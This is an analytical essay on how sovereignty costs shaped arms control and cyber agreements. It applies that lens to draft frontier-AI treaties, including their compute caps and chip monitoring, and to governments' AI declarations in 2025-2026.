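When Reagan first proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, the Soviet Union had hundreds in place and the United States had not yet deployed any in Europe. The Soviets would have given up existing weapons if the United States cancelled planned ones, and their negotiators walked out when the American missiles began to arrive in 1983. By 1987 the treaty would also remove American missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes, so Gorbachev could gain something he valued, although he gave up more than twice as many missiles.

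Soviet attitudes to secrecy had also changed after Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and made openness part of his programme. In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of military activities at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 states agreed on measures to reduce the risk of a surprise attack. No state could refuse an inspection, but none had to accept more than three a year. The Stockholm document was politically binding but not a treaty, so the Soviet government first tried out such inspections without being legally bound to accept them.

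The ban was also easier to verify than a limit on numbers. Even one missile after the deadline would be a violation, so inspectors did not need an accurate count and could do their job with less access.

The final obstacle to more inspection came from the United States. Early in 1987 Washington proposed inspections almost anywhere, and Moscow showed it was willing to accept very extensive ones. American intelligence agencies and defence firms then considered what Soviet inspectors might see, and by late summer the United States had narrowed its proposal to listed sites. Coe and Vaynman treat such less revealing inspections as the key to agreement. The record partly supports them, but the missile balance and the Soviet leader had also changed. Because these changes came together, the case can't show how much each contributed.

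The treaty shows that two rivals with strong armies will accept foreign inspectors at military sites if they get enough in return. Like the other nuclear treaties between them, it gave third parties no role, and a joint commission discussed disputes. Moscow and Washington gave up a great deal of secrecy but kept the authority to interpret the treaty.

### Two outcomes in cyberspace

Governments have held two separate negotiations on computer networks. One produced voluntary norms on what states may do to each other, and the other produced a binding treaty on crime. The comparison is useful because the technology is the same in both.

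In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour. States should not, for example, deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. All UN members endorsed them again in 2021.

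States have not divided over whether to go further in the way that sovereignty costs would suggest. Russia, which often invokes sovereignty, has asked for a binding treaty on state conduct. The United States and its allies have resisted, arguing that existing international law already applies and that a treaty would be difficult to verify, since cyber weapons are code that officials can copy and hide, and it is often hard to prove who launched an attack. Western governments also suspected that Russia wanted rules that would justify censorship. Because they had capable cyber forces, unequal gains could explain their preference for norms, as could doubts about verification and a concern for control.

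The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime began with a Russian initiative in 2019, over Western objections, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus in December 2024. More than 60 states, not including the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It will enter into force after 40 ratifications. Its members must criminalise offences such as illegal access to computers, give their police powers to preserve and search electronic data, and help each other with investigations.

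Article 5 of the convention protects sovereignty by requiring members to carry out their obligations in line with sovereign equality, territorial integrity and non-intervention in each other's affairs. It also says that the convention does not entitle a state to exercise powers on another state's territory that belong exclusively to the other state's authorities. The drafters took this language almost unchanged from earlier United Nations conventions on organized crime and corruption. A French detective who needs data from a server in Brazil, for example, asks the Brazilian authorities, who can refuse if the request would harm Brazil's sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

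The clause addressed a dispute over the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which lets police in one country obtain data stored in another if a person with lawful authority over the data consents. Russia called this a violation of sovereignty and stayed out. It was willing to sponsor a binding treaty on much the same crimes that left each state in control of access to its own territory, as we would expect if delegation or foreign entry had been the obstacle. Control may not have been its only motive, since the new treaty also covers cooperation on a wider range of serious crimes, which critics fear will help governments pursue dissidents.

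The two negotiations differ mainly in whose conduct they restrain. The crime convention binds governments to act against private offenders, which most of them want to do anyway, whereas a treaty on state conduct would restrict their own intelligence services and armed forces. Both would be equally binding, so binding force alone can't explain why governments accepted one and avoided the other.

### Exemptions, managed access and the right to leave

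The "supreme interests" withdrawal clause came from the Moscow negotiations of July 1963. Harriman reported to Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he wanted the clause partly because it would help the president win the Senate's consent. Gromyko opposed it, arguing that a state that left for supreme reasons of its own would merely be exercising its sovereign rights, so the clause was unnecessary and might damage public opinion (State Department, *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*). Hailsham told Gromyko that the clause was valuable because it limited the right to withdraw (State Department, *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*).

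Moscow offered its own wording, which Washington complained would let any party cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* called such an arrangement "totally illusory" and predicted that the Senate would reject it. American officials distinguished the power to break a treaty, which every state has, from a right to withdraw under its terms.

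Under the final article, in the text published by the American Presidency Project, each party may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" and judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy. However, the events it cites must relate to the treaty's subject, and it must give three months' notice. Both sides already had such events in mind, since the Soviet Union was worried about French tests and the United States about Chinese ones.

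Governments have rarely used these withdrawal clauses. North Korea invoked one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The United States used similar clauses to leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after it accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The table compares the ways in which governments reduced the loss of control, or tried to, in the seven negotiations.

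| Negotiation | Outcome | How governments reduced the loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No treaty | The Soviet Union offered inspection under the Security Council, where it had a veto |
| Nuclear tests | Binding partial ban | No inspectors, underground tests exempt, withdrawal clause |
| Chemical weapons | Binding ban | Managed access, American exceptions in domestic law, withdrawal clause |
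| Biological protocol | No treaty | The draft offered managed access |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Binding ban | Listed sites, no third party, withdrawal clause |
| State conduct in cyberspace | Voluntary norms | No legal obligation |
| Cybercrime | Binding convention | Sovereignty clause, grounds for refusing requests, withdrawal clause |

Four of the seven negotiations ended in a binding treaty, and each of those treaties had a withdrawal clause and at least one other protection. Governments refused outright in two cases and chose a pledge in one. These are well-known negotiations, not a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about treaties in general. But the pattern fits Vaynman and Volpe's finding that states mostly avoided or restricted inspection of widely used weapon technologies.

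Reducing the loss of sovereignty helped negotiators reach agreement when the treaty remained useful. Satellites and distant sensors could detect an atmospheric test, and inspectors at listed sites could confirm that a whole class of missiles had been eliminated. In 1946 no less intrusive arrangement was available, because the United States would not give up its bombs without an international authority strong enough to stop other states from building them. The biological weapons protocol faced a smaller version of the same problem. Its managed access rules protected laboratories by limiting what inspectors could see, and the US government already thought inspectors would see too little to detect cheating.

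## What draft treaties on frontier AI would require states to give up

Researchers outside government have drafted treaties on frontier AI that set out, clause by clause, what a strict limit would require states to give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a particularly detailed draft, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The agreement would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last decades, although people could go on using existing AI systems.

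Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty and that the numbers in their draft are guesses. Real negotiators would probably weaken the text, as they did in arms control. If the danger is as great as the drafters believe, the draft is better evidence of what a limit would need than of what governments would sign.

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions. Other states could join the agreement but would have no seat on the council unless it admitted them.

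### Training runs

The compute cap would make it illegal to train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times as many, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap.

Giving up larger models is mostly a cost of compliance. States would lose control over changes to the cap and approval of smaller training runs below it. A director-general who saw a security risk could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to agree.

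Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. The developer would have to open its code and data to supervised review, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing. An inspector from either country could therefore block a project in the other, such as one at a university in Ohio or a company in Shanghai. A French laboratory would need both approvals, but France would have no say over anyone else's runs.

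Abbott and colleagues' delegation scale understates the sovereignty cost of this clause, because it measures authority given to third parties, and a rival state is not a third party. Many governments would rather be refused by a neutral agency than by an adversary.

### Chips

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. The chips would remain their owners' property, and the owners could still run existing models on them.

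Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips because a cluster that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training. Such small clusters would be hard to find. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

The technical body could order a data centre to switch off its chips if it could not verify what the chips were doing. It could also require devices that let the council disable chips remotely. The council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Sales of chip-making machinery, even between members, would need consent from both the United States and China.

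The draft has no national-security exemption, so it would cover military and intelligence data centres if they were large enough. The technical body could, however, use more automated checks at those sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. In past arms control negotiations, governments bargained down access to secret sites more often than any other demand.

### Research

A cap on computing power would not, on its own, limit AI performance for long. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would monitor training that used less than that.

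The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Member states could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research and would have to punish people who conducted it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, possibly with someone from the home state present, and could place auditors inside some organizations.

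Restricting research imposes the highest level of sovereignty cost in Abbott and Snidal's account, because it limits what a state may let its own citizens study and say. The wording is also vague, since it covers research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence and scientists disagree about what would. Most of the power would go to whoever applies the phrase, as it does to a court interpreting a vague treaty.

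The United States already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is compatible with free speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field.

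### Inspection and intelligence

Members would promise not to hide AI sites from each other's satellites and other surveillance, or to interfere with that surveillance. They would also have to protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum, and treat as void any contract that forbids them to report violations.

If someone produced credible evidence of a secret project, the council could order a challenge inspection. The host state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors and would face at most 20 such visits a year. But the council needs consensus, so the United States and China, unlike any other member, could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The host would also have to approve the individual inspectors, which would give every state a way to delay inspections.

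### Amendments and the use of force

An amendment would take effect for every member once the United States and China agreed to it. Other governments could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Brazil, for instance, could join and later be bound by new obligations that neither its government nor its congress had approved.

The draft also authorizes "Protective Actions" against any state that appears to be developing superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. Sanctions and diplomacy would normally come first. If they failed, a member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The other members agree not to retaliate against a proportionate action or treat it as aggression. Unauthorized training that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser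 would not have to prove intent.

The attacking state would judge the evidence, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

A treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it, so Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which they read as covering pre-emptive action. Lawyers dispute that reading. Scher and colleagues answer that states will act pre-emptively anyway, and that explicit rules could restrain them. Their draft forbids annexation and regime change and requires the attacker to explain publicly what would make it stop. These rules might limit abuse, but they do not substitute for the consent of a state outside the agreement.

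### Leaving

A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice under a "supreme interests" clause like those in arms control treaties. During those 12 months, it would have to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or destroy them, under the council's supervision. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

States would have to surrender the chips because modern data centres are so fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the banned level. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of them would pass it in under three hours. A state that kept such a data centre could therefore pass the banned level within hours of its year's notice of withdrawal ending.

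This clause weakens Hathaway's and Patrick's reply that a state keeps control because it can leave, since a state that left would lose its AI industry and still be bound by the main prohibition.

### Rating the clauses

The table rates the draft on Abbott and colleagues' scales. The ratings are judgements, and delegation has two columns because the draft treats its two leading members very differently from the rest.

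| Clause | Who takes the decision from the state | Obligation | Precision | Delegation by the United States and China | Delegation by other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | The treaty text, then American and Chinese inspectors | High | High | Medium | High |
| Chip tracking | Technical body | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Research limits | Technical body's research division | High | Low | Medium | High |
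| Surveillance | Other members' intelligence services | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Council | High | High | Low | High |
| Amendments | Council | High | Low | Low | High |
| Protective Actions | The state that attacks, with later review | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal | Council, over the chips | High | Medium | Medium | High |

Washington and Beijing would delegate more authority than Washington and Moscow did in their nuclear treaties, but they could block most decisions they disliked. Other states would accept something close to hard law, controlled by two foreign governments.

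The high ratings for obligation depend on the text being a treaty, which its verbs leave slightly in doubt. Treaty drafters usually write "shall" to create a legal duty. Scher and colleagues use it in places, but they often write that each party "does not" do something, which is more common in pledges. A court would probably still read the text as binding because it also has provisions on violations, entry into force and withdrawal.

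### A lighter design

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed leaving most decisions with national governments, each of which would regulate its own developers. Firms would notify their government before a very large training run, protect their models from theft, report on their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Over time, governments might also require firms to get approval before starting a run or releasing a model.

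An International AI Agency would help align and monitor these national systems. A separate agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any state whose system the agency had not certified. Belfield thinks this pressure could work because many steps of the supply chain have only one to three companies.

Belfield's design would leave states much more control than the stricter draft. A Japanese regulator would decide whether a Japanese firm could train a model, and the agency would judge only whether Japan's regulation was adequate. His threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times the stricter draft's cap. Crossing it triggers scrutiny instead of a ban, and he expects the threshold to rise. He describes one proposal for checking data centres in which auditors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared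 run, but the auditors would learn nothing about the work itself.

The design rates lower on the obligation scale, because a state that declined to regulate would mainly lose access to chips. It rates somewhere in the middle on the delegation scale. Most of the sovereignty cost would fall on countries that import chips, since the exporters would be extending controls they already operate.

The design would do less to reduce the danger. It sets no common ceiling, so every government could approve larger and larger training runs and still keep its certificate. A country that learned to make its own advanced chips could ignore the agency. Belfield also says the scheme would be much less compelling if AI progress stopped depending on huge amounts of computing power. His later steps include audits and inspections of data centres, so the design might only postpone some of the intrusion.

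### A council of two

The draft did not have to give the United States and China the lead. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create something closer to an ordinary international organization. All members would meet every year, with one vote each. A 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, without vetoes, and ten elected states. Most decisions, including those on challenge inspections, would need only a majority.

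Under that version, eight of the 15 members could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre against the host's wishes. A council of two removes this risk for the two states whose participation matters most, and it can act quickly when they agree.

When the two governments disagree, the treaty body can't act. The most likely serious violator is one of the two, and a government hiding a project would vote on whether to inspect it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

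The smaller council also makes joining less attractive to other states. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because of American and Chinese influence, access to chips and, if necessary, sanctions. A state that joined for those reasons would have little reason to stay committed if the United States and China fell out.

Not every change from the earlier version gave national governments more control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a training run could normally go ahead if the agency hadn't responded within 30 days. The later draft requires written approval from both inspectors, so a run can no longer go ahead without a response.

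### Verification by the rivals themselves

The earlier version assigned monitoring to an international agency, which would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. In the later draft, the technical body coordinates, and the United States and China each run their own verification using their intelligence services. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both countries, unfiltered.

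This lets Washington and Beijing act on their own evidence, without having to reveal how they got it or rely on the word of an international staff. Scher and colleagues think both would insist on separate verification in any case.

The agreement loses a neutral finding of fact. If American intelligence reported a hidden Chinese data centre and China denied it, the other members would have to choose whom to believe, and the American evidence might be too secret to show them. The arrangement also gives the United States and China detailed information about everyone else's AI industry. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off suggests that this would worry a third country more than an agency that kept its files confidential.

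### A fixed term and a short notice period

Finke starts from a similar compute cap but assumes that NATO's members and China have signed and that no one can switch off another state's chips. States would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. He argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, so he judges designs partly by how much sovereignty they preserve. He ranks this criterion below accuracy (whether the limits end when the danger has really passed) but above ease of verification and precedent.

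The agreement he recommends would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member states themselves would have to agree to them. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He doubts that states would let a council of experts decide, since a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts.

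A member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The event Finke has in mind is a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. Just over a quarter of the 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau had notice periods of four months or less. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

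The short notice period protects a departing state at the expense of the remaining members. The departing state would still have its data centres and could start a banned run the day its notice expired, and the others would have had four months to prepare instead of twelve. The fixed term has a similar weakness, which Finke acknowledges. Companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race, and the renewal date would give lobbyists a deadline to organize around.

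Finke's draft would let members leave to compete with a state outside the agreement, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would let them stop that state by force. Finke's draft requires less of members, but it lets them leave in the situation the agreement exists to prevent.

### What China's system would accept

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, combines a 20-year halt on the most powerful systems with national regulators that have some independence from politicians and can close projects and revoke licences. Critics object that China, as a one-party state, is unlikely to create such a regulator, and that even a formally independent one would give way under pressure from the Communist Party or a favoured company.

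In Krasner's terms, this is a cost to domestic sovereignty, because the treaty would rearrange authority inside the state. Chinese leaders could find this harder to accept than foreign inspectors. China already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian nuclear sites, where the agency works with Chinese bodies that belong to Party-led ministries.

Local government is another weakness in the critics' account. Provincial officials may protect an AI company from Beijing as well as from foreigners because it brings growth and prestige. During the air pollution campaign that began in 2013, officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. China could also have less reason to comply once it no longer needed imported chips, which is a problem for Belfield's design too.

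The critics don't rule out an agreement with China. They suggest requiring competent regulators whose work outsiders can verify, as in the nuclear sector, rather than independent ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly does this already. It requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency but doesn't require the agency to be independent, and it relies on American verification of China instead of trust in a Chinese regulator.

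Other clauses seem likely to cause similar trouble. China would have to let American officials question its scientists, and let its citizens report state secrets to a foreign body and then claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues note that paying whistleblowers might look like paying people to betray their country, and they chose not to include payments, but the asylum clause is open to much the same complaint.

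## What governments have said and signed on AI, and how well sovereignty explains it

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a treaty like the ones researchers have drafted. Their officials have made many speeches about who should govern AI, and governments have endorsed some declarations, refused others, and written a few binding rules that exclude national security. The speeches are weak evidence of how much sovereignty matters, because a minister who defends "sovereignty" may dislike foreign authority, want to keep a technological lead, or have a commercial interest. Comparing the texts a government accepted with the ones it refused is more useful.

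### American refusals

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in 2023. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also argued that governance must be local, and described international efforts as either purely symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

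The last phrase describes a sovereignty cost, but Kratsios went on to use "sovereignty" differently, telling the delegates that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people. He said countries should get it by quickly adopting the best components available, which he identified as American, while their own firms catch up. He also announced new financing programmes for buyers. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance as a step towards this kind of sovereignty.

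In that sense, a country can become more sovereign while depending more on a foreign supplier. The US government decides which chips American firms may export, and Kratsios reminded his Indian hosts that the previous administration had put their country in a second tier of buyers.

On 23 September 2026 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. The Turkish broadcaster A News reported that he also saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. His first argument is about who decides, but the second is partly about whether development should pause at all, and someone who believed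 it would also oppose a pause proposed by Congress.

President Trump has talked mainly about winning. He told the General Assembly a day earlier that whoever wins superintelligence (SI), his government's new word for AI, "wins", and that the United States led China "by a lot". On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The word "globalist" suggests foreign control, but "anything to control or stifle" would include American rules too. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* adds that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

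### What Washington endorsed

Despite Kratsios's speech, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Just before the declaration's release, Common Dreams (2026) reported that the United States apparently would not endorse it, but the official text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists the United States, China and Russia as endorsers. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that late additions brought the total to 91 countries and organizations.

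Signing took almost no control away from the endorsers. They promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text. They mostly "take note" of frameworks and platforms that others have set up, and none accepted a limit on any AI system.

The Trump administration had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that its decision to sign in New Delhi might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though it rejects binding rules. That reading is reasonable, but the Paris declaration was also non-binding, so legal form can't explain why Washington refused one and signed the other. The content had also changed, and MeriTalk points out that the New Delhi wording on innovation and industry-led voluntary measures matched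 positions the administration already held.

Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Loss of control is a weaker explanation for a United Nations vote held in the same month as the New Delhi summit. The General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel writes reports and has no power over any government. American diplomats called it an overreach of the UN's mandate, so they may have feared what a UN body would later do with the panel's findings.

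### China's support for UN governance

China's government published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, the government supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also asked countries to respect one another's sovereignty, told companies that offer AI products abroad to obey local law, and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which the government suggested placing in Shanghai.

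These two commitments conflict less than they might seem to. China has a veto in the UN Security Council, and most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. A UN body built on the equality of states would therefore take little sovereignty from China unless its members gave it inspectors or binding votes, which the Chinese proposals do not request. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, China supports an institution with wide membership and very little delegation. The demand that foreign companies obey local law would also protect the Communist Party's control over what chatbots tell Chinese users.

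At APEC, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Xi had asked in the summer for more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems, but domestic agencies could provide all of these. China has also refused pledges. Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer point out in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that it declined to join a non-binding blueprint on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, which came out of a 2024 conference in Seoul. The blueprint would have given no outsider any authority over the Chinese military.

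### Binding rules that leave out national security

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. It is the first binding treaty on AI, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. Parties agree to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

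A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though in those activities it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Each state therefore decides for itself when to invoke this exemption. National defence falls outside the convention altogether, so a state need not invoke an exemption for its armed forces.

The rest of the treaty also leaves states considerable control. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address their risks by other measures. Parties report to a conference of the members, and no court can rule against them. McBride and Thierer complain that such texts consist of ambiguous principles with little clarity on how to carry them out. That ambiguity is an advantage to a government worried about control, because the government will interpret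 the principles itself.

The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, delegates far more. It is a regulation that binds all member states and the companies that sell in the EU. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test the models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

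The Act leaves national security entirely to member states, whoever carries out the work, including private contractors for an intelligence service. It also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a firm sells a model to both the army and the public, the rules still apply to its public sales.

A court ruling may help explain why governments wrote the exclusion so broadly. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected several governments' argument that they could escape EU law on private communications merely by stating that they had acted for national security. Abbott and Snidal expect delegation to bring unforeseen sovereignty costs of this kind, and governments that remembered the ruling had good reason to fix the boundary in the text.

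The Act is still the strongest example of states accepting outside authority over frontier AI, but two facts weaken it as a precedent for a treaty. European governments already had a common legislature, regulator and court, so they did not have to create them. Most of the developers above the threshold are also American or Chinese, so the heaviest burden falls on companies from outside the EU. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, resisted binding rules on frontier models until shortly before the final deal.

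### Agreements with rivals and with partners

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Ben Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) draws on a White House fact sheet and notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. If a government decides for itself what to report, it gives up hardly any control. VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, reported that in mid-November the channel was not yet working and warnings still depended on direct contact between senior officials.

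After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later says that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second would let a commander order an attack and leave every later decision to machines.

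VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Oral promises can bind a state, as in 1933, when an international court held Norway to its foreign minister's spoken assurance about Greenland. But the court knew what the minister had said because he had recorded it, and here even the American account has two versions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower point, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

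The United States has been readier to sign agreements with its partners. It leads Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect infrastructure such as ports and computer networks. China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

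An earlier Pax Silica statement bears more directly on sovereignty. In June 2026 the State Department published a list of countries that had committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jeffrey Bean counts 35 signatories in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* and mentions criticism that the initiative is non-binding. Even so, Washington had asked other governments for an international promise about their domestic regulation. Three months later Kratsios told the Security Council that each country should regulate for its own people.

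### Autonomous weapons

For more than ten years, states have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. They can act early, as in 1995, when they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely.

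On 21 November 2026 a conference of the parties in Geneva reached a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules soon, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

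A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for an instrument. The United States had voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but voted against one in 2025.

A mandate to negotiate would not have bound the United States to anything. Under the consensus rule it could have blocked the final text, and the Senate could have rejected the treaty. Opponents of the mandate may have feared the political pressure that a draft treaty creates. They also had a reason to keep the talks going, because governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had grown tired of the same forum and written their treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008, where no military power could block them.

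### Five explanations

Sovereignty costs are one of at least five reasons a government might resist binding limits on AI. For each reason, the table gives a prediction that doesn't follow from the others.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty costs | The government accepts a limit as a pledge, or under its own regulator, but refuses the same limit as a treaty or under an outside body |
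| Race for advantage | It refuses limits on itself while working to limit its rival |
| Doubts about verification | It accepts limits that are easy to check, refuses those that are hard to check, and asks for better inspection |
| Uncertainty about the technology | It prefers short or easily revised commitments and supports efforts to learn more |
| Industry pressure | Its position follows that of the companies, even when they ask for rules |

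#### Sovereignty costs

Autonomous weapons provide the best support for this explanation. Since 2012 the US Defense Department has required its weapons to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2021 American diplomats proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, and in 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that more than 50 states endorsed. The United States had limited itself at home and supported a pledge but would not negotiate a treaty, much like Norland in the imagined case, which keeps to its lower catch for years and still won't sign. The match is imperfect because many supporters of a treaty want to ban weapons that target people, which American policy allows.

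The EU AI Act's exclusion of national security also fits the sovereignty explanation. The Commission's staff could test a model used by an intelligence agency with much the same methods they use on a commercial one, but governments accepted a common regulator for commercial models and refused one for models used in intelligence work.

Outside military matters, the prediction does badly. The table sets the American response to six texts beside their legal form.

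| Text | Binding? | Power given to an outside body | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes | Very little | Signed under Biden, not ratified |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | No | None | Refused |
| Membership of the UN scientific panel, 2026 | No | Power to report | Voted against |
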